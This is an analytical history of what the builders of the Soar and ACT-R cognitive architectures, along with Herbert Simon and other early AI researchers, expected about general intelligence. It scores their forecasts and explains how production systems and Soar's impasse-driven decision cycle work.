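# When the builders of Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures expected general intelligence

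## The researchers, their systems and how their expectations are scored

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of a mind or an artificial agent: its memory systems, its learning mechanisms and the procedure by which it decides what to do next. The agent's knowledge is not part of the architecture, because it changes with experience. From the 1980s to the 2000s, a small group of psychologists and computer scientists wrote such architectures as running programs, each intended to model the whole mind rather than a single skill. The two best known are Soar and ACT-R. Several of the people who built them hoped that this work would lead to machines with general intelligence. They published much of what they expected, and enough time has passed to check it.

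Allen Newell (1927–1992) of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh was the central figure in the Soar group. He and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote some of the first working artificial intelligence programs and shared the 1975 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who had both worked on his projects as graduate students. By 1987 Laird was at the University of Michigan and Rosenbloom at Stanford. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, developed ACT-R with Christian Lebiere, his co-author on the 1998 version of the theory.

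### Architecture, knowledge and productions

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) compares an architecture to a building, counting the foundation, roof and rooms as part of it but not the furniture. Newell preferred to compare the architecture to a computer's hardware and the knowledge to its software. In the 1980s, researchers used the same Soar program to solve sliding-tile puzzles and to do part of the job of configuring minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, loading different rules for each task.

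Those rules are productions: if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory, the store that holds whatever the agent is dealing with at the moment. Newell published a toy example in 1973, which Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, reprint in their account of his career. Working memory starts with five items: AA, QQ, (EE FF), RR and SS. The letters mean nothing. There are four productions, and if several match at once the one highest on the list fires:

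1. If AA and BB are present, mark AA as old.
2. If CC and BB are present, print "HI".
3. If DD and an item beginning with EE are present, add BB.
4. If AA is present, add CC and DD.

At the start, memory contains neither BB nor DD, so the first three productions cannot fire. The fourth can, and it adds CC and DD. Memory has room for only five items, so RR and SS drop out. Now production 3 matches and adds BB. That completes the conditions of production 1, which turns AA into (OLD AA), so neither production 1 nor production 4 can match again. Production 2 then prints "HI". Firing does not change its conditions, so it prints "HI" again and would keep doing so.

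The order 4, 3, 1, 2 came from matching the rules against memory, and nobody wrote it down. That is much of why productions appeal to people who want a general system. A programmer can add a piece of knowledge without rewriting a procedure, and a program that can write its own productions can learn. Soar learns by chunking, which stores the result of a subgoal as a new production. Unlike the toy program, Soar fires every matching production at once and leaves the choice of the next step to a fixed decision procedure.

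### From the Logic Theorist to Soar

Soar's builders traced its direct roots to 1956 and the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. It worked by heuristic search, using rules of thumb to decide which transformations of formulas to try. The program contained only knowledge about logic, so in 1957 the three began the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in which they separated the machinery for solving problems from the description of any particular problem. GPS picked the action that would most reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal, and if it could not yet take that action, it treated the obstacle as a new problem. When Newell and Simon compared GPS with transcripts of people thinking aloud, they saw people drawing on many small, independent bits of knowledge that fitted no single method,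 and they adopted productions as a way to write these down. A project of the late 1970s tried to grow a very large production system by instruction alone. Newell called it "a first-class failure", and its productions had lacked any higher organisation. Newell and Laird looked for that organisation in problem spaces, which are sets of states and the operators that move between them, and the result was the first Soar, in 1982. Laird and Rosenbloom recall that in the summer of 1983 they and Newell decided to bet on Soar as an architecture for general intelligence and to make it the centre of their research.

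The expectations for Soar came from a group whose senior member had spent almost thirty years building systems of this kind and had himself called two of them failures.

### ACT-R and the smaller projects

ACT-R came from the study of human memory. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace the system back to HAM, a memory model that Anderson and Gordon Bower published in 1973. In 1976 Anderson added production rules, an idea he took from Newell's work, and named the result ACT. ACT\* followed in 1983 and ACT-R in 1993. Ritter and colleagues still judge the system strongest at modelling memory.

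ACT-R's productions work on a store of remembered facts, and researchers use it to predict what people will do, how long they will take and where they will make mistakes. One model, by Dario Salvucci, drives a simulated car while dialling a telephone, so that its user can predict how much the dialling will impair the driving. Researchers judge a model by how well it fits human data, so a perfect ACT-R model would make the same mistakes as people and work at the same speed.

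Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, says that ACT-R's primary goal is to model human behaviour and Soar's is to build general AI agents. Anderson and Lebiere therefore had less reason to make forecasts about machines, but they still needed to say how much of human cognition ACT-R would eventually cover.

The division is not strict. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, name ACT-R next to Soar among the few architectures explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. Laird himself notes that people have used ACT-R for agents in the real world and Soar for modelling human behaviour. His account deserves more weight on the builders' main purpose because he compares two systems in detail, while Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort 84. Langley and colleagues support it, describing ACT-R as "concerned primarily with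 modeling human behavior". If an ACT-R author did make a claim about machines, it still counts as a forecast like any other.

Besides Soar and ACT-R, the same community had smaller projects, including ICARUS, which Pat Langley and his colleagues used for agents in simulated worlds, and David Kieras and David Meyer's EPIC, whose treatment of perception and movement was later built into ACT-R. Kotseruba and Tsotsos put the number of cognitive architectures at around three hundred. Most had little influence outside their own laboratories, and the statements worth scoring come mainly from the Soar and ACT-R groups.

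### The three-part goal of 1987

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, open with a list of what the system is to be able to do:

1. work on the full range of tasks, from the highly routine to extremely difficult open-ended problems;
2. use all the problem-solving methods and representations that these tasks require;
3. learn about every aspect of the tasks and of its own performance on them.

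They add at once that Soar achieves this "only in part".

The rest of this report uses this list to judge general intelligence. There are dozens of definitions, and anyone choosing one in 2026, knowing the outcome, could decide the verdict by the choice. Soar's builders wrote this one before they knew how things would turn out. It doesn't require any particular mechanism, so it also applies to systems without productions. It has three parts, and a system can satisfy one and fail another, so applying it is more informative than arguing over whether a program "is" a general intelligence.

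Laird and colleagues set no level of skill, so a program that plays chess badly still counts as working on chess. Later statements from the same community are more demanding. Langley and colleagues write of agents with the same capabilities as humans, and Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, of agents whose capabilities "approach those found in humans". Where the level matters, it has to come from the particular statement being examined. The scope of "the full range of tasks" is also a little uncertain. In their abstract, Laird and colleagues limit it to cognitive tasks, which seems to leave out manual dexterity, but they also list interaction with an external environment among the major things Soar still lacked. The sensible reading is that the goal includes acting in an environment but not manual dexterity.

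The three-part goal also gets no verdict, because the phrase "is to be able to" expresses what Soar's builders wanted it to do, not what they predicted it would do. Only statements about whether, when or by what means a system would reach the goal get verdicts.

### Kinds of statement, verdicts and firmness

A *dated forecast* is a statement that a capability will exist by a certain year or within a certain number of years. A *program target* is a capability with a deadline in a funded project or an official research plan. Program targets need separate treatment because the deadline is partly a condition of the funding, and the people who agreed to it may privately have expected less. An *undated expectation* is a statement that something will work, or will be enough, with no date given.

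Each statement gets one of four verdicts, on the evidence up to October 2026.

| Verdict | Dated forecast or program target | Undated expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The capability existed, as described, by the deadline. | The means that the author named did what the author expected of them. |
| Partly met | A part of the capability that the author had specified existed by the deadline. | They did it for part of the range that the author had in mind. |
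| Not met | The deadline passed without the capability, even if it arrived later. | The builders had to add what the author had expected to do without, or decades of work did not bring the result. |
| Cannot be scored | The deadline lies ahead, a stated condition never came about, or no record of the outcome exists. | The author named nothing that anyone could check, or declined to predict. |

Some expectations can be scored even though they have no date. The architecture builders often claimed that a certain set of parts would be enough for intelligence. If they later added a part they had expected to do without, the expectation failed. If a researcher says only that machines will one day be intelligent, the verdict has to be "cannot be scored", because no passage of time can prove her wrong.

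In their 1987 paper, Laird and colleagues listed what they had not yet demonstrated with Soar. The most important items included planning deliberately, picking up new tasks automatically, creating new representations, learning in further ways, and recovering from errors in what Soar had learned. They expected most of the missing mechanisms to need no major extension of the architecture. This expectation can be scored without a deadline, by checking how later versions of Soar handle each item.

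An expectation is harder to score when the builders added nothing and the result never came, because a defender can always ask for more time. The verdict is then "not met" as of late 2026, but this is weaker than a verdict based on changes the builders made themselves. A rival's success would not settle the case either. If someone reached the three-part goal by quite different means, that would show that Soar's mechanisms were not necessary, but not whether they would have been sufficient.

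The last element is *firmness*, or how strongly the author committed to the statement. It has three grades, which depend on the wording of the statement and the sentences next to it, never on the author's reputation for optimism.

*Plain* statements contain no reservation such as "perhaps". For example, Langley and colleagues observed in 2009 that business and government increasingly needed integrated intelligent systems and not just better components, and added, "This demand can be met by an increased focus on system-level architectures".

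*Qualified* statements come with a stated reservation or condition. The 1987 expectation about missing mechanisms is qualified twice, since it covers only "most of them" and the authors grant in the same sentence that any one of these mechanisms could force them to modify the architecture. A forecast conditional on something that never happened, such as continued funding, cannot be scored.

In an *open* statement, the author declines to predict. In the same paper, Laird and colleagues write that they have "no indication yet about where the limits of chunking lie" as a general learning mechanism. Five years later, Laird and Rosenbloom found it still "too early to predict" what would become of Soar. Newell had done the same in 1955, when he presented a design for a chess program and wrote that its mechanisms were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Open statements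 are always marked "cannot be scored", but the record includes them so that a researcher who declined to predict in one place is not listed as having promised success there.

How firmly a forecast was stated never changes its verdict. A hedged forecast that failed is "not met", just as a confident one would be. The firmness grade is relevant to how much the failure should count against the forecaster.

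## What they said about dates, and how firmly

Herbert Simon made the clearest dated forecasts in this tradition between 1957 and 1965, before Soar and ACT-R existed. He began making them while he and Newell were working on the Logic Theorist and GPS. Newell and the younger researchers also discussed how much work remained, but they were much vaguer about how long it would take.

### Simon's ten-year and twenty-year forecasts

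People who repeat Simon's forecasts often leave out the text around them. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, traced many of them to their original sources and quoted them in context. The earliest come from a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and published with Newell the next year. Simon claimed that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected their abilities to grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

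Simon's prediction is close to the first item on the list that Soar's builders drew up thirty years later, to work on the full range of tasks. He stated it plainly, but "a visible future" has no end date, so the verdict is "cannot be scored". Muehlhauser suspects that Simon meant the next few decades, because other predictions in the talk had a limit of ten years.

Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast is "not met", because its deadline was 1967 and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, until 1997. The music forecast "cannot be scored", because Simon did not say which critics he meant or how many had to agree. Both statements are plain, because he expressed no doubt about what machines would be able to do.

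According to a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser cites, the first AI researchers expected the essence of great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. On that view, predicting when a computer would become chess champion was nearly the same as predicting when general intelligence would arrive. The view was wrong because Deep Blue could only play chess, and its eventual victory did little to support the expectation of general intelligence.

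Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, though Muehlhauser gives 1960. The deadline was therefore either 1980, two years before the first version of Soar, or 1985, three years after it, when Soar could do a handful of tasks. The forecast was not met by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that nobody could reduce to a program, and services that depend on meeting face to face. But comparative advantage means relative efficiency. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging, it is still more efficient to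 have the machine keep the books and the person dig. Simon could therefore believe that machines would be able to do people's jobs and still expect people to keep them. He introduced the first claim with the word "technologically" and the second with "economically". The context shows that he did not foresee a world without human work, but it does not weaken his plainly stated claim about what machines would be able to do.

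Newell played a smaller part in this than Simon. His name is on the 1958 publication, but the twenty-year forecast is Simon's alone. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed "Simon and his colleagues" shared this view. Minsky was guessing at what others thought, so his remark cannot count as a forecast by Newell.

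### Newell's thirty-year argument of 1973

Newell's best-known statement with a number of years in it is about psychology. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell 1973) comments on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. Newell admired the papers but doubted that they were adding up to anything. He had first thought of picking one speaker, counting that person's papers since the doctorate, projecting the rate forward to retirement, and asking where psychology would be once all those extra papers existed. He decided this was too harsh on guests, so he asked the same question of the whole field.

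He wrote that psychologists discover a phenomenon, run a flurry of experiments on it, and then argue over which side of an opposition explains it. He listed 59 phenomena in a few minutes, then added 24 oppositions, such as nature versus nurture and serial versus parallel processing. Thirty more years at this pace would produce about a hundred new phenomena and forty new oppositions. He could not convince himself that the results would add up "even in thirty more years of trying", or with another 300 papers as good as the ones he had just heard.

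One of his examples is an experiment in which a person hears three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three different items in the right. People find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all from the other than to report them pair by pair. Donald Broadbent had explained this eighteen years earlier by the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers followed. In 1972, while Newell was preparing his comments, two more psychologists published a new explanation, based on how long each item has to wait in short-term memory. Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter.

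He blamed psychologists' theories for leaving out the control structure, which determines which mental operation comes next. The same person can do the same task by quite different methods, so without a control structure in the theory, somebody could always think of another method that would produce the same data. He also blamed researchers for carrying only loose summaries of one experiment into the next, so that a new result could contradict a great deal of earlier work without anyone noticing.

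Newell then suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task themselves. They could study all of a single complex task, such as chess. Or they could write one program that performed many different experimental tasks, taking in the instructions for each, or one that took a standard intelligence test. Soar and ACT-R are recognisably attempts to build one program for many tasks. Newell already had production systems in mind for this, since they were the only model of human control processes he knew of.

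He attached no date to any of these suggestions. He wrote only that the work so far on the single program was a beginning that showed "a certain promise". He did not claim in the paper that the new method would succeed within thirty years, and his doubt that the old one would succeed in that time does not show that he expected the new one to.

The paper's last sentence does give a year, 1992, which Newell picked because it was his own retirement date. He had opened by describing himself as half distressed and half content, and at the end he returns to the contented view. Maybe, he writes, psychologists should simply carry on with their game of twenty questions, and maybe all is well and by 1992 "we will have homed in to the essential structure of the mind". This is an open statement about what might happen if psychologists ignored his advice, an outcome he doubts throughout the rest of the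 paper. Quoting it as Newell's forecast for a theory of mind, let alone for a thinking machine, reverses his meaning.

The thirty years in Newell's doubt ended in 2003. The doubt was conditional on psychologists carrying on as they were, and some did not. Anderson and Newell himself spent the decades after the paper building the kind of system it recommends. Newell also gave no test for whether the results had added up. The verdict is therefore "cannot be scored". The firmness is "qualified", because so much of the paper is about Newell's ambivalence.

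Newell was more cheerful about AI, where he felt that "we have the ingredients of accumulation". He wrote that new programs did what their predecessors had done and more, that Terry Winograd's recent language system was a real advance on earlier ones, and that robots were doing significantly better than before. He gave no date for intelligent machines, though this was a natural place for one.

### What Newell and his colleagues said later

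Many of Newell's later remarks survive in Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), the programme of a symposium his friends held in his honour three months after his death. It reprints passages from his papers and lectures alongside recollections by people who had worked with him.

In 1976, Newell and William Wulf described intelligence as one of the great scientific mysteries and said that whole areas of it had never received any detailed scientific attention. They wrote that "it will be some time before enough of the picture accumulates" to see what was essential. Newell was less guarded in an interview around the same time. He said he did not believe in a future where machines and people would each do what they did best. He expected machines to keep getting smarter and not much to be left for people to do. He stated this expectation strongly but, again, gave no year.

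The same volume reprints "Fairy Tales", a talk he gave in 1976 about the future of computing. Computers were becoming smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable, and he expected that they would "ultimately" be small and capable enough to put intelligent behaviour into ordinary objects. His examples include brakes that know how to stop on wet roads and a little box that works out its owner's income tax. Each of these devices has only one job, so the forecasts are only weak evidence of when he expected general intelligence.

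By 1990 Newell was writing about unified theories of cognition, his name for a single set of mechanisms meant to explain all of human cognition. He thought psychology had reached the point where such theories were possible: "I do not say they are here. But they are within reach". This was optimistic, but "within reach" is too vague to check against a date.

His most useful remarks on time come from a December 1991 lecture about his own career. One slide lists, without a schedule, what still had to be done for Soar. It needed the right architecture, continuous learning from experience and from its environment, and easy communication with the outside world. It also had to live a long time, do all its tasks at once, acquire a sense of history, place and self, and learn from a social community. The only numerical target was growth to between 100,000 and a million associations. He ended the slide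 by calling Soar "simply a next project", rather than a final one. His son Paul recalled a maxim from the same lecture, to choose a final project that will outlast you, and said his father did not think Soar would be that project.

The slide and the maxim are the nearest thing to a time estimate from Newell's last years. He expected important work to remain after Soar, and he thought a scientist should plan for work to remain after his own death. This suggests that he did not expect the three-part goal of 1987 to be reached soon, but that is an inference from his attitude, and one story in the volume counts against it. Laird remembered that around 1985, when Soar was going well, Newell began asking how to put emotions into it. Laird was alarmed and wanted to finish what they had started.

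Newell wrote the invitation to the symposium in May 1992, the year he had named in his 1973 paper. He predicted that cognitive science would "someday" provide another striking confirmation of the view that the universe works by mechanisms. He added that one could argue researchers were well on their way, but "we still have an immense distance to go".

A quarter of a century later, in 2018, Laird, Rosenbloom and Lebiere discussed the prospects for artificial general intelligence in Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI*, and still none of them gave a date. The confident forecast in the headline is the magazine's. Rosenbloom called the state of the research "a very complex question without a clear answer". He described AI as moving in cycles, in which a technology outgrows its narrow beginnings, people get excited, and then they are disappointed when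 they discover its limits.

The remarks of Simon and the architecture builders about time, in order:

| Year | Who | Statement | Verdict | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | "In a visible future" machines will handle the full range of human problems | Cannot be scored | Plain |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Not met | Plain |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will write music that critics accept, within ten years | Cannot be scored | Plain |
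| 1960 or 1965 | Simon | Machines will be capable of any human work within twenty years | Not met | Plain |
| 1973 | Newell | Piecemeal experiments will not add up, "even in thirty more years" | Cannot be scored | Qualified |
| 1973 | Newell | "Maybe", by 1992, psychologists will have found the structure of the mind anyway | Cannot be scored | Open |
| Mid-1970s | Newell | Machines will keep getting smarter and leave people little to do | Cannot be scored | Plain |
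| 1976 | Newell and Wulf | "It will be some time" before the essentials of intelligence are clear | Cannot be scored | Plain |
| 1990 | Newell | Unified theories of cognition are "within reach" | Cannot be scored | Qualified |
| 1991 | Newell | Much remains to be done, and Soar is "simply a next project" | Cannot be scored | Open |
| 1992 | Newell | "Someday" cognitive science will succeed, but the distance is "immense" | Cannot be scored | Plain |
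| 1992 | Laird and Rosenbloom | It is "too early to predict" what will become of Soar | Cannot be scored | Open |

The verdict on "within reach" applies only to its timing. Whether one theory came to cover human cognition is a separate question that can be answered without a date.

### What other AI researchers forecast

The vagueness is less striking because not everyone else named years, though several people did in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the explosive growth of machine intelligence at 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. His descriptions of the machine vary, but his central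 estimate moved from 1979 to 1994 between 1959 and 1970.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. That forecast is still repeated, but it is probably not his. Minsky denied having said it, and Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser points out that the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

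Some researchers were more cautious. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much military problem solving on their own before 1980. He said the period when people and computers would work as partners might last ten years or five hundred. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI project, told a journalist in 1977 that the necessary work would take "five to 500 years".

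In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when machines would have adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent expected this within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later. So a year before Newell's paper came out, only a minority of those surveyed shared Simon's twenty-year horizon.

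After that the dates almost disappear. The collection Muehlhauser used has 65 forecasts by individuals, but only three are from 1971 to 1992, a period that includes the first decade of Soar and most of ACT's development. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were made by projecting computer power forward until it matched an estimate of the human brain's. By this measure, Newell and his colleagues were like nearly everyone else in AI. Muehlhauser himself describes a weakness in the collection, however. Contractors for MIRI, an AI safety institute, assembled it, and 41 of the forecasts come from a circle of 1990s futurists or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People with other contacts might have found other forecasts, including some by architecture researchers.

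Researchers gave dates again once surveys asked for them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of researchers from 2012 and 2013. The median answers were an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. Those dates have not yet arrived, so the forecast "cannot be scored". At least one respondent, Francisco Herrera, connected the goal with cognitive architectures. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, he writes that the design of new architectures "in the coming years", together with modern hardware and mass access to information, would help researchers move towards machine intelligence. He was talking about architectures that did not yet exist, and one comment doesn't show how many others agreed with him.

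### Why the builders named no year

One explanation is that they had learned from Simon's mistakes. Lebiere told Engadget that in the early days people "to some extent, over-promised and under-delivered", that this ended abruptly in the early 1980s, and that researchers then narrowed their aims. His dates are doubtful, because the histories that Muehlhauser read mostly put the loss of confidence in the early to middle 1970s and describe the early 1980s as a boom in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. But AI researchers were certainly discussing the danger of over-promising when Soar began. In 1984, a year after Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom decided to bet on Soar, senior researchers on a panel warned younger colleagues about inflated expectations and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow.

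Caution learned from failed forecasts can only be part of the explanation. It fits the timing well, and it ought to have affected Newell more than most, since his name was on the 1958 predictions. But in 1955, before there were any failed forecasts to learn from, he had already declined to predict whether his chess program would work. Muehlhauser also found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how quickly their authors expected the field to advance, so silence was normal even when optimism was at its height.

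The habits of academic writing explain this better. Simon announced his ten-year predictions in a talk, and the twenty-year one comes from a discussion of how automation would change the work of organisations. Newell's remarks about thirty years and about 1992 come from a commentary, where he was free to speculate. A technical paper about a program has to describe what the program does, and reviewers have no reason to ask when the larger goal will be reached. The 1987 Soar paper follows this pattern, with reservations about what the design could do but no date for the larger goal.

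The architects also had no trend to extrapolate. Moravec and Waltz could estimate a year from the growth of computer power, but Newell's 1991 list consists mostly of abilities that nobody knew how to build, such as a sense of self or learning from a community. A researcher who thinks the main obstacle is missing theory has less to base a date on than one who thinks it is missing hardware. Neither Newell nor his colleagues gave this as their reason, but it fits what they did say.

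The remaining possibility, which there is good reason to take seriously, is that they did name years, in places that have not survived or that few people look at. Richard Lewis, one of Newell's last students, remembered him working early in the morning on the next proposal to keep the group funded. Researchers have to promise results by a certain time in such proposals, although the promises usually concern particular capabilities. Stuart Card, a former student at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, used to telephone Newell every Thursday night, partly to discuss theories that went far beyond the current version of Soar. Rosenbloom, another former student, said at Newell's memorial service that Newell put too many ideas into each paper and published too many papers in obscure places, so that many of his best ideas "got buried in the literature".

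Newell's 1973 paper, his later remarks in the symposium volume, the 2018 interview and the forecasts that Muehlhauser counted for 1971 to 1992 contain no year by which a builder of Soar or ACT-R expected general intelligence. This finding does not cover a great deal of other writing, including *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Simon's memoir of Newell, and the work that Laird, Langley, Anderson and Lebiere published through the 2000s. A definite date in any of these would change the verdicts, but another "someday" or "within reach" would not.

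## The expectation that Soar's design was close to complete

The 1987 Soar paper gives no year for achieving general intelligence, but its expectation about the mechanisms Soar still lacked can be checked. This requires knowing what the architecture already contained, which a small puzzle from the paper illustrates.

### How Soar decided what to do

The eight puzzle is a tray of nine cells that holds eight numbered tiles. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty cell, one at a time, until they reach a required arrangement. Laird and colleagues use this example:

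```
start      goal

2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Soar treats the puzzle as a search through a problem space, in which the states are arrangements of the tiles and the operators are moves. It works in decision cycles, each with two phases. In the elaboration phase, every production that matches working memory fires. This may allow more productions to fire, and the phase lasts until there are none left. Productions only add information and can't select a move. The information includes preferences, which mark a move as acceptable, for example, or as better than another. In the second phase, a fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to make one choice.

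The first five cycles go like this:

1. A production proposes the eight-puzzle problem space, and the decision procedure selects it.
2. A production sets up the starting arrangement, and the decision procedure selects it as the current state.
3. A production proposes the three legal moves, which are the 6 down, the 7 right and the 5 left. Another production favours any move that puts a tile where it belongs. It marks moving the 6 as best, and the decision procedure selects that move.
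4. Two productions carry out the move by building the new arrangement, which becomes the current state.
5. The empty cell is now in the centre, so there are four legal moves. A production marks moving the 6 back up as worst. Nothing separates the 8, the 1 and the 4, and the decision procedure cannot choose.

This is an impasse, the point at which Soar's knowledge does not settle the next decision. Soar sets a subgoal, here to choose among the three moves, and works on it with the same decision cycle. If no production rates the moves, Soar reaches a further impasse and tries each move internally. In the paper's simplest scheme, a move scores 1 if it brings a tile into its proper cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its proper cell, and 0 otherwise. The 4 is already in place, so moving it scores −1. Moving the 8 or the 1 scores 0, so Soar picks one of them at random. (The 8 is the right choice,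 and leads to the solution in three more moves.) Once Soar can decide, it drops the subgoal, and chunking stores the result.

Soar had four kinds of impasse. Options could tie, as here, preferences could contradict each other, or every option could be rejected. In the fourth kind, nothing changed from one cycle to the next, usually because no production could carry out the selected operator. All of Soar's subgoals came from these impasses, so it responded in the same way to every gap in its knowledge, whatever the task.

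Laird and colleagues had good evidence that they could add abilities to this design just by adding productions. On one small job, their program for configuring minicomputers took 1,731 decision cycles with no guidance on which operators to choose. Adding two productions cut this to 243 cycles, and adding another eight cut it to 150. Soar also used search methods that no one had programmed as separate procedures. Given knowledge of how to compare states and a preference for moves that led to better ones, it behaved like a hill-climbing program, which always takes the most promising next step. Given the information that an opponent made every other move, it searched the way a chess program does.

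All of this evidence was about choosing the next step in a task that a programmer had already described. The paper acknowledges that Soar could not acquire such descriptions from the outside world, and that for the time being its knowledge was "simply posited". The experiments therefore gave the builders more reason to be confident about planning than about, for example, learning a new task.

### The five missing mechanisms

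Laird and colleagues expected to add "most" of the five missing mechanisms, so at least three, "without major extension" of the architecture. They did not define "major", but a new memory, learning mechanism or processing module surely counts as a major extension. New productions surely don't, because they add knowledge rather than change the architecture. Rewriting an existing part without changing its function is closer to adding productions.

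**Planning.** In 1987 Soar could already look a move ahead, and on one task it had managed a simple form of planning by first solving an abstract version of the problem. It could not yet plan deliberately, as other AI programs did. In his 2022 description of Soar, Laird gives the example of a robot that has to reach another room and doesn't know which way to go. The tie between its options creates a subgoal, in which it imagines the result of each move until it finds a route. He stresses that planning comes from impasses and not from an additional module. He doesn't date the first success, but in *30th Soar workshop*, a report on the Soar researchers' 2010 meeting, an attendee already called symbolic planning "an old strength of Soar". Programmers usually had to write by hand what the planner needed to know about the effects of its actions, but this added knowledge and didn't change Soar's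 design, so the verdict is "met".

**New tasks.** For this item the 1987 paper cites work by Hayes and Simon on understanding written problem instructions, so a system that learns a task from a teacher counts. In 1993 Scott Huffman's Instructo-Soar learned new procedures through natural language, using productions to understand sentences and carry out instructions. Progress afterwards was uneven. At the 2010 workshop, Shiwali Mohan presented an agent for the video game Infinite Mario that asked its teacher which of three verbs to apply to a coin or a monster. After three answers it had learned all it could from instruction.

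Rosie, which began in 2011, went much further. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, as well as jobs for a mobile robot such as making deliveries and patrolling a building. The teacher explains the goal of a game, the legal actions, what counts as failure, and the meaning of words such as "captured". But Rosie understands only restricted language, and Laird admits that it makes little progress unless a person guides it closely. It also keeps what it learns about a task in semantic memory, a separate store of facts that the builders added to Soar after 1987. The verdict is "partly met", because the earlier system needed no new part but was narrower than Rosie.

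**New representations.** A task representation is the set of terms in which a program describes a problem. In the eight puzzle, the choice of representation changed how many productions Soar needed. Korf, another AI researcher, had devised a table of 35 sequences of moves that leads from any starting position to a given goal. Soar needed 112 productions to store this table when Laird and colleagues described the board as a grid of numbers, but only 61 when they described how the tiles lay relative to each other and to their proper places. People thought of this better description, which a program that could create representations would have found itself.

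Rosie builds a description of a new game, but it relies on what its teacher says. Laird included the ability to learn new abstract concepts on its own among the things Soar most lacked, and his long but partial list of Soar agents has none that reformulates a problem unprompted. The verdict is "not met", though only in the weaker sense that the result never came. The researchers were evidently looking for help outside the architecture, since the Soar group's *Publications* list includes titles from 2024 and 2025 about eliciting problem specifications from large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots.

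**Further types of learning.** Soar learned from instruction without a new part, but its builders had to add reinforcement learning (learning from reward), so this item is "partly met". The next section covers it in more detail.

**Recovery from errors.** Soar's typical learning error was to store an overgeneral production, one that also fired in situations where it was wrong. In 1995, Doug Pearson's IMPROV compared the predicted effects of Soar's actions with the observed effects, and corrected Soar's knowledge when the predictions were wrong. According to Laird, Pearson did this by combining an existing model of category learning with knowledge about detecting such mismatches. IMPROV corrected only knowledge about actions. In 2022, Mazin Assanie described a new version of chunking, which was already part of Soar. It is meant to stop Soar from storing overgeneral productions, not to help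 it recover from them. The verdict is "partly met".

| Missing in 1987 | Achieved? | New part of the architecture? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planning | Yes, by 2010 at the latest | No | Met |
| Acquiring new tasks | In part, from 1993, and more broadly from 2011 | Not in 1993, but Rosie relies on semantic memory | Partly met |
| Creating new task representations | Only from a teacher's explanations | Unknown | Not met |
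| Further types of learning | In part, from 1993 | For some types | Partly met |
| Recovering from learning errors | In part, in 1995 | No | Partly met |

Whether "most" of the five mechanisms came without a major extension depends on how complete each one has to be. The paper refers to mechanisms that nobody had yet "demonstrated", and by that standard the builders did well. Planning, learning a task from instruction and correcting a false belief each worked in at least one Soar program that, as far as Laird's account shows, used no new module. But a general intelligence would need each mechanism in full, and only planning meets that standard. Laird warns against the easier standard. He writes that researchers tend to take a few examples of a capability as proof that it will work on every task, and that a harsher judge would mark many of Soar's capabilities as partial. The forecast as a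 whole is "partly met", and its firmness is "qualified".

### Three gaps without a forecast

The 1987 paper mentions three more gaps but does not predict how they would be closed, so this report does not judge them. Soar could not interact with an external environment, acquire declarative knowledge (facts as opposed to skills) from one, or use complex analogies. The first two gaps led to the largest changes in Soar's design.

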